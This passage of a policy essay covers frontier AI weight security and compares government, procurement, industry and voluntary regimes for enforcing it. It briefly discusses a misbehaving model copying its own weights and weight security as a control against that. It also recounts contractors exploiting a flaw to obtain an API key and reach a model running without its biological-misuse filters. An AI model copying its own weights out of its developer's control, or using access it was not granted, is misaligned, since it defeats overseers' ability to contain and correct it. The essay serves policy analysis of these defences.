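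The report does not accuse either company of breaking a promise. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excluded attacks by states and sophisticated insiders from the start, so a company that met it would have about the level of security that the Financial Times described at Anthropic. The more serious question is whether the promised level of security is high enough for the models these companies now have.

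A warning issued two days before the report suggests that it is not. On 2 December, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other US officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. Gupta writes that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software that could break some of the standards protecting financial systems, communications and national security information. According to World Journal, an adversary that stole such discoveries, or made them independently, could in theory decrypt large amounts of sensitive Western data. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that foreign agencies may already be storing encrypted messages to read later. A theft could therefore expose secrets sent years earlier. A mathematical discovery is also short enough to steal without exceeding a cap on outbound data.

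Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, that defending against advanced state-backed threats required more investment, and that government and industry had to work together. ProtoThema reports that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company named a security level or disputed the one the newspaper reported.

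Rosen said stronger protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access. She expected these measures to slow the companies down and have a real economic cost.

### What Anthropic concedes

The best evidence about Anthropic's security comes from the company itself. It publishes a report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods, as Gupta recounts. It said it was investing in stronger safeguards and did not believe that any leading developer had yet reached the required level.

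The first admission is consistent with the anonymous sources and deserves more trust than they do, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses. The claim about other developers is weaker evidence, because Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' networks and the claim makes Anthropic's own position look better.

The report also describes an incident with outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* recounts that a few people at companies that label training data exploited a flaw to get an API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The access was available for several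 weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip. It contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, but its own monitoring had missed weeks of unauthorised use of one of its best models. Outside information also led Google to discover Linwei Ding's uploads, which it could have found in its own records. The contractors had little skill or money compared with an intelligence service. Someone trying to copy the model could also have used the same key to collect answers for distillation, from a model with some of its safeguards missing.

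In the August report, Anthropic also lists weight security among the measures that could block a misbehaving model, along with isolated test environments and reviews of code changes. This is sensible, since many of the barriers that stop a person from copying the weights would also stop the model from copying them.

The report's assessment of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Such a review may catch gaps in an argument, but it can't replace an independent inspector who can test whether the controls exist.

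### Four ways to check a developer

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) describe who might do that inspecting. They examined how the United States enforces security in industries such as chemicals, nuclear power, electricity and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and the security field. From this they developed three hypothetical compliance regimes and a fourth, looser arrangement.

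| Model | Who sets the standard | Who inspects | What failure costs | Existing regime it follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A Commerce Department agency, under a new law | The agency's staff, with NSA or CISA testers | Fines, suspended training, public naming | Chemical plants and nuclear reactors |
| Authorisation for federal use | The office that runs FedRAMP | Accredited private assessors | Loss of permission to serve federal agencies | FedRAMP, for cloud services |
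| Industry certification | A committee of a developers' consortium | Accredited outside auditors | Loss of the certificate, public naming | The payment card industry's rules |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, with guidance from NIST | Government testers, where a company wants them | No formal penalty | None; it extends help that agencies already give contractors and others |

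Under a proposal for government-enforced standards, Congress would turn NIST's centre for AI standards into a regulator with a five-member board, which the president would appoint and the Senate confirm. The regulator would sort models by the computation used to train them. Those above 10²⁶ calculations would face the strictest rules, which combine fixed requirements at about SL3 with goals at SL3 and SL4. The EU presumes systemic risk at 10²⁵, so a model between the two thresholds would be classed among the riskiest in the EU but only as medium-risk under this proposal.

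Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident. Those in the top tier would also undergo audits and government break-in tests. A company that failed an audit would get a deadline to fix the faults, such as 30 days for critical ones. If it missed the deadline, fines for a critical violation would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day.

Mitch and colleagues suggest capping total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, such as 2%, which a company earns in about a week. If a safeguard would delay an important product by several months, paying the fine could be cheaper than installing the safeguard. So the power to suspend training is likely to matter more to a large developer than the fines do.

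The precedent for chemical plants also shows that a mandatory regime lasts only as long as the legislature supports it. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce it.

**Authorisation for federal use.** This approach needs no new law. The White House budget office would issue a policy, and federal purchasing rules would require AI suppliers to obtain an authorisation valid for about two years. The required security level would depend on the data a model handles. SL1 to SL3 would be enough for personnel or financial records, but national security systems data such as law-enforcement records would need SL4, and secret or top-secret material would need SL5.

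If the December report is right, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could qualify for the two upper levels. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was impossible, so a strict reading would leave the government without any frontier model for its most sensitive work. Officials would face pressure to grant exceptions. In a similar case, agencies tired of delays at FedRAMP used cloud services it had not certified.

The approach would close a gap, however. Mitch and colleagues point out that agencies can already use frontier models through approved clouds, but developers do not have to apply the full set of controls to the systems they use to build those models. An attacker could tamper with a model during training, and the government could then install the compromised model in a secure cloud. The Pentagon's future contractor rules could close part of this gap for military suppliers.

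Under industry certification, developers would form a consortium to write a common standard. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept the consortium's audits and decisions. It would publish a register of certified models and could expel companies that did not fix their faults.

Engineers who run such systems know which measures work, and companies tend to take rules more seriously when they helped to write them. But in the payment card industry, researchers found that some approved scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The electricity industry also began with voluntary rules, which some companies did not fully follow. Its standards body eventually asked Congress for the power to punish them, and Congress granted it in 2005. A consortium of AI developers would have no such power, and a leading company might decide it could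 do without its certificate.

Under **self-regulation with government help**, agencies would offer developers threat intelligence, test their defences and help vet their staff. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposes measures of this kind, including voluntary NSA threat detection for sites that hold frontier weights and a small trial of secure machines for running finished models. The case for such help is strong whatever else a government does, and CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* argues that the government's intelligence and long experience in cybersecurity would help companies secure their systems. The weakness of this approach is that companies can refuse the help, including those that need it most.

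Mitch and colleagues judge the expected security of the four models to be high, medium, medium-low and low, in the order above. They could not establish which existing regimes produce the best security, because there is little public data and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI developers. Compliance is probably higher where the law requires it, but the study does not measure by how much.

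### Where current arrangements fit

The Trump administration has so far favoured voluntary measures. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets the government examine certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* adds that the NSA's director uses a classified process to decide which models count, and that the order rules out mandatory licences. The process measures how well a model can hack, so the government might learn that a model is dangerous without learning how well its developer protects it from theft.

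Some observers think the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the administration's framework as a de facto licensing system and notes that the government had not published it or made clear which models it covers. If companies in practice need the government's approval to release a model, officials could also make better security a condition of approval. An unpublished framework would be a poor way to do this, because customers and other countries couldn't see what officials required.

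On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord falls between industry certification and self-regulation because it involves outside auditors, as a certification scheme does, but has no legal force. A company that ignores the auditors risks only public criticism and the president's disapproval.

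The accord's value will depend on what the auditors measure. If they check a company against its own policy, Anthropic could pass while remaining vulnerable to attacks by states, because it never claimed that its 2025 standard would stop them. An audit against RAND's SL3 controls would be more informative, and would also settle whether the Financial Times was right.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess both the models and the safeguards. Evaluators working inside a company could see things that an annual auditor misses, such as a temporary security exception still in place after a year. They would also become insiders, so they would need the same vetting and restrictions as staff.

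An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers from 2028. This is closer to government-enforced standards because the audits don't depend on a company's goodwill. Mitch and colleagues think a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, checks and penalties, and the law covers only the checks. Auditors can't make up for vague requirements, and a state may struggle to find people who understand attacks by intelligence services.

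Congress could also override the law before it has much effect. A draft bill that two House members released in June 2026 would override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it in 2027 and it covered the audit duty, Illinois could not enforce that duty until 2030. The draft may change or fail, but it gives developers a reason to delay spending on preparations.

### The case for compulsion

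Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, said AI companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

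The economic argument, which Nevo also made for his SL5 plan, is that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft and falls behind its rivals if it spends heavily on security. For example, if a foreign agency stole a model that could break encryption, the theft would hurt banks, embassies and hospitals, most of which would have no contract with the developer. Mitch and colleagues found similar reasoning behind the rules for nuclear and chemical plants, whose neighbours would bear much of the damage from an accident or attack.

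A rule that binds every developer stops rivals from gaining an advantage by spending less on security, at least among companies under the same government. Some developers have asked for common standards. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic urged the US government to write technical standards for AI security, including for confidential computing.

The record of voluntary promises supports the argument. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause when competition made it hard to keep, and six months later told the public that its defences could not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers. It deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure did not itself protect the model weights, which stayed on the same machines.

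It is unclear whether a president could compel developers without Congress. An analysis in Lawfare considers three existing laws that might allow mandatory vetting of models and quickly dismisses two. The third, the Defense Production Act, gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies would have little reason to rebuild their data centres to meet rules that a court could strike down, so compulsion probably needs a new law.

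### Cost, speed and rules that freeze

Opponents of mandatory security standards say they would cost too much. SL4 calls for dedicated security staff, new hardware and separate machines, which small developers could not afford. Applying the rules only above a high computation threshold answers most of this objection, because very few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and those that do already spend heavily on chips. Such a threshold would still miss a small model distilled from a dangerous one, so the regulator would need the power to add models based on their capabilities.

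The loss of speed is a harder objection to answer. If American developers slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the United States could lose the lead the rules were meant to protect. But poor security can lose that lead faster. A developer that is six months ahead and slows its work by 10% loses about 18 days over half a year, while a theft of its best weights could erase the whole six months at once. Whether the rules are worth the delay depends on how likely a theft is and how much the rules reduce that likelihood, and no one has good figures for either.

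A third objection is that standards go out of date. An official review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years, and some plants thought it no longer applied to them. AI changes much faster than chemical engineering, so a detailed rule about accelerators could be out of date before an agency finished consulting on it. Security staff would then spend their time satisfying the auditor. One expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues warned of this kind of box-ticking.

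Regulators can avoid some of this by setting a goal and leaving the method to the company. RAND's example is to stop sophisticated state attackers from reaching, removing or tampering with the weights. But as with the SL5 prototypes, a test team's failure to break in does not prove that a state would fail too. Fixed rules are better for well-understood measures, such as physical login keys and a register of copies, because anyone can check compliance. Goals are more suitable for the higher security levels, where nobody yet knows the best method. The law could schedule a review of both the rules and the goals every year or two.

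The regulator would also need enough staff. The US office that enforces the privacy of health records lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose. An AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies, but it would have to compete with the developers for a small group of specialists. Until it hired enough of them, a mandatory standard might go largely unenforced.

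In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that frontier AI creates real security risks and expects states to tighten their control over it. He fears that this could concentrate power dangerously by putting the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or "capricious political appointees". Security inspections need not have this effect, because inspectors have to see how a company stores its weights but don't need to run the model, copy it or decide who may use it. A law could set those limits and give the job to a civilian agency, with NSA staff only testing the defences.

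These objections are stronger for SL5 than for SL3. Most of what SL3 requires already exists, RAND has published a list of controls for it, and the two companies are reportedly close to meeting it. A law that made SL3 compulsory for the largest developers would therefore cost them relatively little and would stop a future competitor from doing less. It would also require protection against sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic's 2025 standard left out. SL5 depends on chips that manufacturers have not yet made and on vetting that only a government can do, so Congress could not usefully order companies to meet it by next year. Congress could instead require plans from them, fund part of the research, and let inspectors check their progress each year.
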